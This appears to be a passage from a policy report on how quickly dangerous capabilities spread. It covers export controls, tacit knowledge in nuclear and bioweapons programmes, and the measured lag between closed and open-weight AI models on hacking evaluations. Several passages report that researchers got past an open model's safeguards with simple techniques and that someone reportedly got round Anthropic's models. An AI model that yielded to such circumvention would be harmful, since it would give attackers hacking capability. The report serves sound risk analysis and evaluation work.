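The case against controls is strongest where serious buyers with money were refused. Nigeria wanted an armed drone and got one from China, and German banks wanted strong encryption and got it from Brokat. A control that sends such buyers elsewhere delays them by about as long as it takes to sign another contract. It also helps fund a competitor outside the controlling government's power and reduces what that government can learn about the market. Brokat, for example, did not have to explain its products to the NSA, as companies applying for encryption licences did.

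Even the threat of a refusal can lead buyers to seek other sources. Europe built its own navigation satellites partly because the United States could deny it the GPS signal, and the Gulf states are now looking for satellite images that Washington can't withhold. Kelevitch doubts that they have found them. Switching suppliers gets around a control only if the new supplier is willing to ignore it. The United Arab Emirates has five radar satellites that it controls itself, but a Finnish company helped to make them, and Finland follows European export rules. By July, Europe had shown that it would delay images of the Gulf of Oman when Washington complained.

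That condition separates the cases fairly well. American and European satellite companies answer to governments that usually cooperate. The sellers of Chinese drones and the Russian exploit broker do not, and Iran does not cooperate either. The Wassenaar members tried to meet the condition for encryption in December 1998, when they agreed to review exports of mass-market products with keys longer than 64 bits. The agreement came too late to help much, since the United States announced nine months later that it would end most of its own limits.

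The two cases also conflict less than they seem to, because they often describe the same control at different times. The Israel limit worked in 1998 but was pointless by 2020. Much of the evidence that controls shifted sales to other suppliers also concerns states and companies rather than non-state groups. China's drone sales to Nigeria took business from American manufacturers, but they did not give Boko Haram a Wing Loong.

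### The world without the control

Every claim about how long export controls delayed the spread of encryption in the 1990s depends on what would have happened without them, which nobody could observe. A few other comparisons can partly substitute for that missing evidence.

Export controls left Americans free to use any encryption they liked at home, but the National Research Council found that few used it. This suggests that low demand also explains much of the low use abroad, and the council's committee concluded that the controls and low demand probably both limited use there. The comparison is imperfect because firms complained that making separate products for home and abroad was impractical, so the export rules also weakened what some Americans could buy.

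Netscape made two versions of its browser, which gives a better comparison. From about 1995 the export version had weaker encryption than the American one, and by early 2000 the difference had gone. The control therefore delayed strong encryption by roughly five years for foreign users who left the browser unmodified. The delay was shorter for those willing to install Fortify, a free Australian program that from 1997 could switch on the strong encryption in the export version.

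Comparing the years before and after a rule ends gives a biased result in nearly every case here, because governments tend to lift a control when it has stopped working. The Kyl-Bingaman Amendment requires this by law, and the changes for encryption in 2000 and drones in 2020 both followed years of foreign sales. A control observed only at its end will look useless, even if it worked at first. GeoEye-1 avoids this bias because no foreign rival had caught up when the limit moved, and it is also the case where lifting the limit had the clearest effect.

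The argument that controls merely moved sales also requires a comparison with what would have happened without them. China had military reasons to build armed drones regardless of American policy, and Turkey was fighting a Kurdish insurgency and wanted an arms industry. American refusals to sell may have brought their exports forward by a few years or hardly at all. Similarly, the growth in foreign encryption products between 1997 and 1999 came during an internet boom that would have produced many of them anyway.

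Restrictions on a running AI model could be easier to study than any of these, because the developer records every request. Anthropic could compare attempts to use Fable to write exploits in the weeks before 12 June 2026 with attempts after 1 July. If the same accounts came back and resumed the same work, the order delayed them by a few weeks at most. Accounts that never came back would be harder to interpret, because the logs wouldn't show whether the user had given up or moved to an open-weight model.

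## Skills that written instructions do not convey

The manager who sold an American contractor's hacking tools handed over files that the buyer could run. A stolen bomb design is much less useful, because its designers knew a great deal that they never wrote down. *Tacit knowledge* is skill learned through practice and from skilled colleagues that written instructions do not fully convey. The need for it may be part of the reason non-state groups have never caught up with governments in nuclear and biological weapons, and is a common reason for doubting that AI will soon help them do so.

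### Can people forget how to build a bomb?

During the Second World War, the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the atomic bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering work that the physicists had underestimated. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi told this story in The Independent.

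*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) draws on interviews with weapon designers and the history of nuclear programmes. Designers said that computer programs only approximate an explosion, so deciding whether a changed design would still work took judgment. Newcomers acquired that judgment over years of working beside experienced people. *Physics Today* quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly".

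"Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons" (1995) concluded that the skill of designing nuclear weapons could be lost. If design work stopped and the designers trained no successors, the weapons would in an important sense be "uninvented". A government could still build them again, but it would have to rediscover much of the work instead of copying it.

Early nuclear weapons programs provide some evidence that written instructions leave out necessary skills. The Manhattan Project took about three years. The Soviet Union took four, even with a spy's description of the American bomb, and Britain took nearly six, even though some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. But both countries also had to build reactors and processing plants with less money than the Americans had, so it is unclear how much of the extra time was due to missing skills.

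An American experiment in the 1960s suggests that people can design a nuclear weapon from published information. According to Nautilus, the weapons laboratory at Livermore asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. They produced a credible design within about three years. However, they never had to build it, and experts at the laboratory told them how tests would turn out when they asked.

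The United States stopped exploding nuclear devices in 1992, which could have started the loss of skill that MacKenzie and Spinardi described. But the laboratories used supercomputers and smaller experiments to train a new generation, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*. Senior managers at the laboratories still said that confidence in the weapons rested on expert judgment. The skill has survived because a government pays to maintain it, which no armed group has been able to do.

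### Germ weapons that disappointed their makers

Biological weapons programmes give stronger evidence, because the raw materials are less scarce. *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) examined the former American and Soviet programmes and found that collecting the necessary information and expertise did not guarantee success. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's later book of the same name, based on extensive interviews with people who had worked in those programmes, concludes that such programmes rarely achieved what their sponsors expected, however much they spent.

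Kathleen Vogel, another scholar who interviewed former Soviet weapons scientists, studied an anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. Its staff had the documents from an older plant and help from people who had worked there, but they still needed several years to make the process work at the new plant. Vogel also studied the work of American scientists who announced in 2002 that they had built poliovirus from its published genetic sequence. One step relied on a preparation that other laboratories struggled to reproduce, even with published instructions.

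Much of the missing skill belonged to teams rather than any one person. Groups that work in secret have particular trouble building this skill, because members can't consult outsiders and often can't talk freely to one another. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found the same constraints in the programmes of South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult.

These findings are a limited guide to the future. The Soviet Union eventually produced biological weapons in quantity, so for a rich state the missing skill meant delay and expense. Most of the evidence also comes from biology done several decades ago, before laboratories could order DNA or buy kits for routine work.

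### Aum Shinrikyo's two programmes

Aum Shinrikyo tried to make both chemical and biological weapons, with the same leaders and much the same money, which allows an unusually direct comparison of the two efforts. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) reconstructed the work in *Aum Shinrikyo* with help from insiders. Some of the interviewees were in prison or on death row, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

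The cult's chemical programme killed eight people in June 1994, when it released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto. On 20 March 1995 the cult attacked the Tokyo underground with sarin. *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 2016) gives the toll as 13 dead and more than 5,500 injured. The cult had hoped for far more casualties, but it had made the sarin in a hurry because it expected a police raid, and the result was impure.

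The biological programme failed completely. In 1993 the cult released anthrax from the roof of one of its buildings in Tokyo, but no infections are known to have resulted. Later tests showed that the cult had used a harmless strain found in animal vaccines.

Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, explained the difference at the launch of the report's first edition. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria," he said, whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). His explanation fits the two outcomes, but the anthrax strain was harmless, and perfect technique would not have made it dangerous. The anthrax failure was therefore partly a failure to get the right material.

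Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, counts only one other known non-state attempt to make and spread an airborne biological weapon, the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a government researcher with access to secure laboratories, sent the letters, but he died before any trial. If the FBI was right, the only one of the two attempts that killed anyone was made by a man who got both his skill and his material from a state.

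### Skill, materials, policing and interest

The table lists first possession by a state alongside the most that non-state groups have achieved. It omits Ivins because he took a state's material instead of making his own.

| Weapon | State | Non-state groups | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear bomb | United States tests one, 1945 | None | At least 81 |
| Biological weapon for mass killing | Japan spreads plague in China, 1940 | None | At least 86 |
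| Sarin | German chemists discover it, 1938 | Aum kills eight, 1994 | 56 |
| Mustard gas | Germany uses it, 1917 | Islamic State makes a weak version, 2015 | 98 |

The scarcity of enriched uranium and plutonium is enough to explain the first row. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists these materials first among the things a country needs for a bomb, followed by specialists, processing plants and somewhere to test. No group is known to have obtained enough of either material for a bomb, so none is known to have reached the point where a lack of skill could stop it. Before the attacks of September 2001, Osama bin Laden met a dismissed Pakistani nuclear scientist and claimed to have the material. Peter Bergen, in CTC Sentinel (2026), thinks al-Qaeda had very probably bought radioactive waste.

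By contrast, skill alone can't explain the 98-year delay for mustard gas, because the chemistry is more than a century old and several fairly poor states have made it. Islamic State made it once it held territory and wanted to. Bergen notes that even then, its gas was weaker than what armies had used in the First World War.

Policing has stopped some attempts. When al-Qaeda in Iraq set off chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007, American forces guarded the chlorine and killed or captured many of the bombers. The official who led the CIA's effort told Bergen that people were dying from the blasts but not from the gas, so both poor technique and policing limited the attacks. Japanese police, by contrast, were slow to investigate Aum because it was a registered religion. The cult had years to develop an anthrax weapon and still failed, so its failure is better evidence about skill than most foiled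 plots are.

Most groups probably never try to build unconventional weapons, because a group that wants to kill people has little reason to spend years on a weapon that may not work. In 2016 one man with a semi-automatic rifle and a pistol, and no training from any terrorist group, killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando, about ten times as many as the anthrax letters killed. Aum was an exception, and kept trying despite repeated failures.

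Tacit knowledge therefore matters most for biological weapons, where the material is easier to get than plutonium and at least one rich, patient group still failed. It matters much less for the other two. The evidence for biological weapons comes largely from a single cult, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

### Four places where a technology can stall

*Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* (Montgomery, 2025) divides the spread of a technology into four stages and lists what can delay it at each. Its main example is A.Q. Khan, who stole centrifuge plans from the European company Urenco for Pakistan's uranium programme and later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea.

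| Stage | What happens | What can hold it up | In the Khan case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | New users get access | Export controls, sabotage, monitoring | Plans and parts reached all four countries |
| Adoption | They put it into production or wide use | Tacit knowledge, complexity, lack of trained staff and industry | Pakistan's design took six years |
| Integration | They change existing systems to use it | Poor management, weak motivation, dependence on foreign suppliers | Libya may have wanted mainly a bargaining chip |
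| Stabilisation | Others try to contain or reverse the spread | Norms, arms control, confidence-building measures | Exposure of the network made it easier to strike deals |

Countries that developed simpler centrifuges themselves took two years on average. Montgomery argues that the stolen plans slowed Pakistan down. The plans were incomplete and described a design that Urenco had already abandoned, and they left out the designers' reasons for choosing particular materials and dimensions. Khan said Iran and Libya "didn't have the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how".

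The argument is persuasive about speed but less so about the outcome, because Pakistan did get its bomb. North Korea chose a better centrifuge design and soon made the parts itself. It now uses centrifuges to enlarge its stockpile, although its first test, in 2006, used plutonium.

The four stages also help to explain why consumer drones and messaging apps reached armed groups and gangs easily. The makers had built the skill into the product, so users can skip most of the adoption stage. A Phantom quadcopter keeps itself steady in the air, and WhatsApp creates and exchanges its own encryption keys. Some skill still spreads through people, such as the drone operators whom Ukraine reportedly sent to Syrian rebels.

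Montgomery expects AI to have little net effect on the spread of nuclear weapons. That is reasonable as long as the main obstacle is getting uranium or plutonium, since a chatbot can't supply either. In biology, the question is whether an AI model can make up for a novice's lack of laboratory skill, as the Phantom made up for a novice pilot's lack of flying skill.

### A trial with 153 novices

By early 2025 AI models were beating specialists on written tests. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models could help beginners at a laboratory bench.

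The study recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. Of these, 76 were randomly assigned to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with the safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each person could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone, and nobody gave them instructions or told them which supplies to use. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

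The three core tasks, out of five, were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together, these three stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict the trial's outcome (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The table shows their median forecast, the rates the trial's designers had assumed, and the actual results.

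| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks, designers' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| All three core tasks, median forecast | 12% | 27% |
| All three core tasks, result | 6.6% (5 people) | 5.2% (4 people) |
| Growing cells, result | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 62.5% | 79.7% |

AI made no detectable difference on the main measure. It did seem to help with growing cells, where the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher success rate on that task, and the difference was statistically significant among regular attenders but fell just short in the full sample. AI users had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

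Nine successes among 153 people are too few to support firm conclusions. With success rates this low, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of finishing the core tasks. Participants also did not have to obtain materials, equip a laboratory or combine the steps into one project, so even those who finished were still far from being able to make a weapon.

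The participants' accounts fit the idea of tacit knowledge. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, presumably because a video can show how a skilled person does the work. Over the weeks, the AI users lost confidence in the models, while the people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

Virologists made the worst forecasts. Their median prediction was that 30 percent would succeed without AI and 40 percent with it. Only 17 virologists made forecasts, but people who have had a skill for years may well underestimate how hard it is to learn.

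### Bad hands or bad advice?

A November 2026 reanalysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, attributed much of the failure to the models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and their colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and at RAND read the participants' AI conversations and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. The first step of that task, working out on a computer which pieces fit together, needs no manual skill.

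Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly, but many had ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones. The notebooks show that only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method in their final attempt. Of those 29, 12 (41 percent) succeeded.

If all 60 had started correctly and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have completed the task, twice the actual number. That estimate is probably too high, since those who started correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. And 17 people who started correctly still failed. But more than half of the 60 went wrong before their laboratory skill could matter, so the trial partly measured the quality of mid-2025 advice.

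Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. Parry's forecasters had expected little change, even after learning the 2025 results. Their median forecast for success with AI was 7 percent if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11 percent in 2030. Those figures now look low for anyone using the newest models, although the DNA task is only one of the three core tasks.

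Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at SecureBio, also dispute how high the barrier is. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they say that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in weeks without a teacher, but that learning to diagnose a new kind of failure takes years. They argue that treating the two as one skill makes the barrier look higher than it is. The trial partly supports their argument, since more than half of the people without AI learned to keep human cells alive, far more than the researchers had expected.

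Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, make a related argument, citing a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemistry to build a bomb. By Danzig's distinction, though, success in following a chemical recipe is weak evidence about biology. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* defends the older view that the hard part is joining all the stages together, which trials of separate tasks cannot test.

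### What newer models have and haven't shown

No laboratory trial of comparable size with 2026 models seems to have appeared by early December. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two other laboratory trials, both from 2025. The first, with eight participants, found no sign that AI helped. Results from the second, with ten, tended to favour the AI group, but the trial was too small to be strong evidence.

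The AI company Reflection published a newer test in November. Novices planned on paper how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, with help from either its model Beam or the Chinese model Kimi K3. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model offers material help. The study can't support that conclusion, because the sample was small, one participant's result was an outlier, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

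AI agents still seem weak at the kind of judgment that MacKenzie and Spinardi's designers described. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave agents the records from 20 real decision points in drug discovery and genomics and asked them what the laboratory should do next. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the criteria. A one-sentence hint often showed that an agent had the relevant knowledge but had failed to apply it.

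Automation could remove the need for manual skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn a plain-language request into an experiment on DNA and run the machines. People still built and stocked the laboratory and repaired its equipment. The person who wants an experiment there no longer needs the skill, but the laboratory's owners do, and they can refuse an order, as a satellite company can.

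### Work that needs no hands

The argument about manual skill mostly does not apply to software. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study in which 57 novices attempted biology tasks done entirely on a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, compared with the 1.4-fold estimate from the laboratory. The two figures measure different things, and several of the computer tasks were multiple-choice tests, which suit AI. Still, the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reasonably concludes that AI may help substantially more with digital analysis than with physical work.

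A hacker's work is entirely digital, so an AI agent can write an exploit, run it, read the error message and try again within minutes, whereas a lab novice whose cells die may lose a week. The agent can also do the work itself instead of explaining it to a beginner, which avoids the misunderstandings that hampered the people in Boston. The September factoring records showed how fast skilled programming can become cheap once agents do it.

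Software work also depends on tacit knowledge, such as a sense of where flaws are likely to be. Colleagues of James Ellis at GCHQ knew of his idea for public-key encryption for years without finding a way to make it work. But that kind of skill produces code and test results that a model can learn from, and a computer can check an attempt automatically. The decades in which no group built a germ weapon are therefore a better guide to biology than to how long advanced hacking will stay with the few who can do it now, at least until somebody repeats the Boston trial with current models.

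## The measured delay between closed and open-weight AI models

Testers have measured how long advanced hacking ability stays with the developers that reach it first, at least in exercises. They compare closed models, which people can use only through a developer's service, with open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, run and alter. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any gang or militia with enough computing power can run it.

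Most of the delays that testers measured in 2026 were between two and seven months. Delays of this kind used to be longer. Google's DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, in November 2020, and outsiders needed about two years to produce OpenFold, a free equivalent. In 2023 outsiders commonly reproduced new AI results within one to two years. Some developers gave their own work away sooner. Nvidia described StyleGAN, which generates realistic photographs of faces, in December 2018 and released it two months later.

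### Counting the months

The usual calculation is simple:

1. Take an open-weight model's score on a test and the date its weights became public.
2. Find the first closed model that scored at least as high.
3. Count the time between the two releases.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the delay with a general index that puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, and its weights were released on 4 November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, 64 days earlier. The delays for earlier open models were 71 days (Llama 3.1 405B), 130 days (DeepSeek-R1) and 95 days (Kimi K3). Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, was 175 days behind.

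By 3 December the figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro had grown from 64 days to 93, although neither model had changed. That level of ability took 64 days to spread. The 93-day figure is the age of the best freely available level of ability, which grows by one day each day until somebody releases a better open model.

Counting backwards like this nearly always gives an answer, because some closed model has usually reached the same level first. But it leaves out levels that no open model has reached, such as the 368 that Claude Fable 5.2 scored. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* instead counts forwards from each leading closed model until an open one matches it, so the newest closed models have no end date. Leaving them out of the average makes the delay look too short, as leaving out nuclear weapons does in the historical record.

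### Seventy tasks and a simulated company

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, published its first analysis of the gap in hacking ability between closed and open-weight models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw or working out what a program does without its source code. A data analyst could do the 18 easiest, while the eight hardest require more than ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt.

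GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. This four-month delay was the same at all four levels of difficulty. V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The other kind of test was the *cyber range*, a simulated network that the model has to break into step by step. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Together, the two kinds of test give the study's main figure, a delay of 4 to 7 months. UK AISI had measured a delay of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September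 2025.

V4-Pro doesn't fit the headline figure. It did worse on the range than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the best closed model of its time. V4-Pro's delay there was therefore at least seven months.

The open models were cheaper to use. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. V4-Pro cost 28 cents and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. An attacker could therefore try about 70 networks with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, which might make up for some of its weakness. (UK AISI used other companies to run the open models, so its real costs may have been different.)

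UK AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the tasks because it has only a few ranges. A model that stops at step 11 may lack a hacking skill or may lose track of a long job. The simulated networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so they probably underestimated those models slightly.

The study also matched the open models only with closed models from before April 2026. That month Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete "The Last Ones". It succeeded in three of ten runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon succeeded in two of ten, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). UK AISI warned that its figures could not be used to predict whether open models would make the same jump.

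### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 came first, in July. In joint testing by UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), it reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). But it completed the range once in ten attempts. Kimi K3 was about three months behind Mythos Preview if one completion is the milestone, though its average progress was still well short of the leaders'.

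Kimi K3 did worse at writing exploits. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The model has to build the most powerful exploit it can from each. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious result, which the American models achieved for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

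The Decoder suggested that the explanation may be *distillation*, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Claude's answers would include few about advanced hacking. A model trained on them could catch up on ordinary tests and still be poor at exploits. This fits the results, but it assumes that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude's answers.

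If blocked answers did hold Kimi K3 back, the effect was short-lived. Z.ai announced the next open model, GLM-5.3, by late August and withheld its weights for two weeks for safety checks. Z.ai's own figures, reported in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, put GLM-5.3 at 54.4 percent on ExploitBench. That was well below the 78.0 percent of Anthropic's Mythos 5, the best model when it was released in June. But GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 on a test of detecting flaws, 84.5 percent to 83.8 percent.

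Other testers also placed GLM-5.3 behind the leaders. The security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, which combines several tests.

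Part of Barry's 6 to 7 months may be time that passed after GLM-5.3 came out. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, wrote on 23 October that the result matched the top closed models of 6 to 7 months ago. That puts the closed models in late March or April, about when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, writing that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived", five months after its announcement. Anthropic has a commercial interest in warning about a free competitor, but its estimate is only a month or two shorter than Epoch AI's.

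### The December result

UK AISI got a clearer answer to the question it had left open in July when it tested Kimi K3.1 Pro. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports results from three new ranges with better security than the old ones. One of them, "Doing Life", is a small company network with up-to-date machines and live antivirus software. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed "Doing Life" in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Neither finished the hardest range, "Zero Energy".

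Moonshot opened its service on 23 October and published the weights by 4 November, so the delay from June was four to five months whichever date is used. UK AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" since July. An open model therefore caught up with the spring 2026 jump in capability about as quickly as earlier open models caught up with much weaker systems.

With only ten attempts per model, scores of three and two are consistent with true success rates anywhere from a few percent to more than half, so one model could still be considerably better than the other.

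The delay also depends on Mythos 5 being the first closed model at this level. Epoch AI describes Mythos 5 as only a modest improvement on Mythos Preview in hacking tests. If Mythos Preview could have done as well on the new ranges, the count should start in April, and the delay would be six to seven months.

Faisal (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that the cost was about $42 per successful run. UK AISI had to switch off Mythos 5's safeguards to test it, whereas Kimi K3.1 Pro attempted every task without modification. This matters for criminals because the closed model they can buy has its safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. Criminals have to wait for an open model of the same ability unless they can get round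 the closed model's safeguards, as somebody reportedly did with Anthropic's models in June.

### Why the estimates disagree

| Source | Open model | Type of test | First closed match | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 hacking tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Index of hacking tests | Closed frontier of 6–7 months earlier | 6–7 months |
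| UK AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three newer networks | Mythos 5 | 4–5 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | Fable 5.1 | 64 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | General index | Fable 5 | 175 days |

In the table, Kimi K3.1 Pro has a delay of about two months for general ability and more than twice that for hacking. Epoch AI's figures show a similar difference. On its general index, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, up from its earlier estimate of three months.

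Hacking ability can spread faster than general ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in general ability and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in hacking. The delay was six months for general ability and four for hacking.

Some of the disagreement comes from developers training their models to do well on familiar tests. On CAISI's run of a public test of repairing real software, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0 percent. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 41.7 and 78.0 percent. The gap was about 6 points on the public test and 36 on the private one, whose questions the developers could not have seen. The private test may also be harder, but CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly worse than Opus 4.6 on it, although Z.ai had rated GLM-5.2 higher at coding.

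The delay is also longer on long tasks. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a gap of four months on a general index but up to eight months on METR's measurements of the length of task a model can complete. UK AISI thought that the trailing developers might be tuning their models to the popular tests, or that open models might be worse at long tasks. In July, GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and almost seven months behind on the network, which fits both explanations.

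Tests also become less informative as models improve. Every model scored at least 95 percent on CAISI's three mathematics tests, so those tests barely distinguish GLM-5.2 from the others. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the gap should not be measured over several years with one fixed set of tests, because each test suits a particular period. Once closed models approach full marks, open models' scores catch up even if the real gap has not narrowed.

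A model's ability can change while its name stays the same. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a month after launching Mythos Preview, Anthropic had a newer version that completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, up from three, and was the first model to finish UK AISI's other range. An open model that matched the April version would still have been behind the May version.

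### Starting the clock inside the lab

All of these figures count from the day a developer announced or released a closed model, which must have been working before then. Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The delays for public-key cryptography in this report count from Clifford Cocks's secret note at GCHQ, so a comparable figure for AI would start when the developer first had the ability.

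Developers rarely publish that date. The table uses invented head starts for Fable 5.1 to show how that date could change Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

| Assumed time in the lab before launch | Days until Kimi's service opened (23 October) | Days until its weights were public (4 November) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 64 |
| 60 days | 112 | 124 |
| 120 days | 172 | 184 |

Two months of private use would roughly double the delay, and four months would almost triple it. Two months would add 29 to 50 percent to a delay of 4 to 7 months, but would not visibly change the 15-year delay for consumer drones. Because AI delays are short, an unknown start date matters far more than it did for the older technologies.

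A two-month head start is plausible. An unreleased Anthropic model had reportedly found an elliptic curve weakness by October, and the public learned of it in December.

Open-weight developers also withhold capabilities. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training before releasing it. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real flaws, a version without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of tasks and the released version solved 81 percent. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 percent. The delay before public release therefore reflects Moonshot's choices about when to publish and what to remove more than how far behind its engineers are. The cuts may not have kept much from attackers, since DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent on the same test, according to Moonshot.

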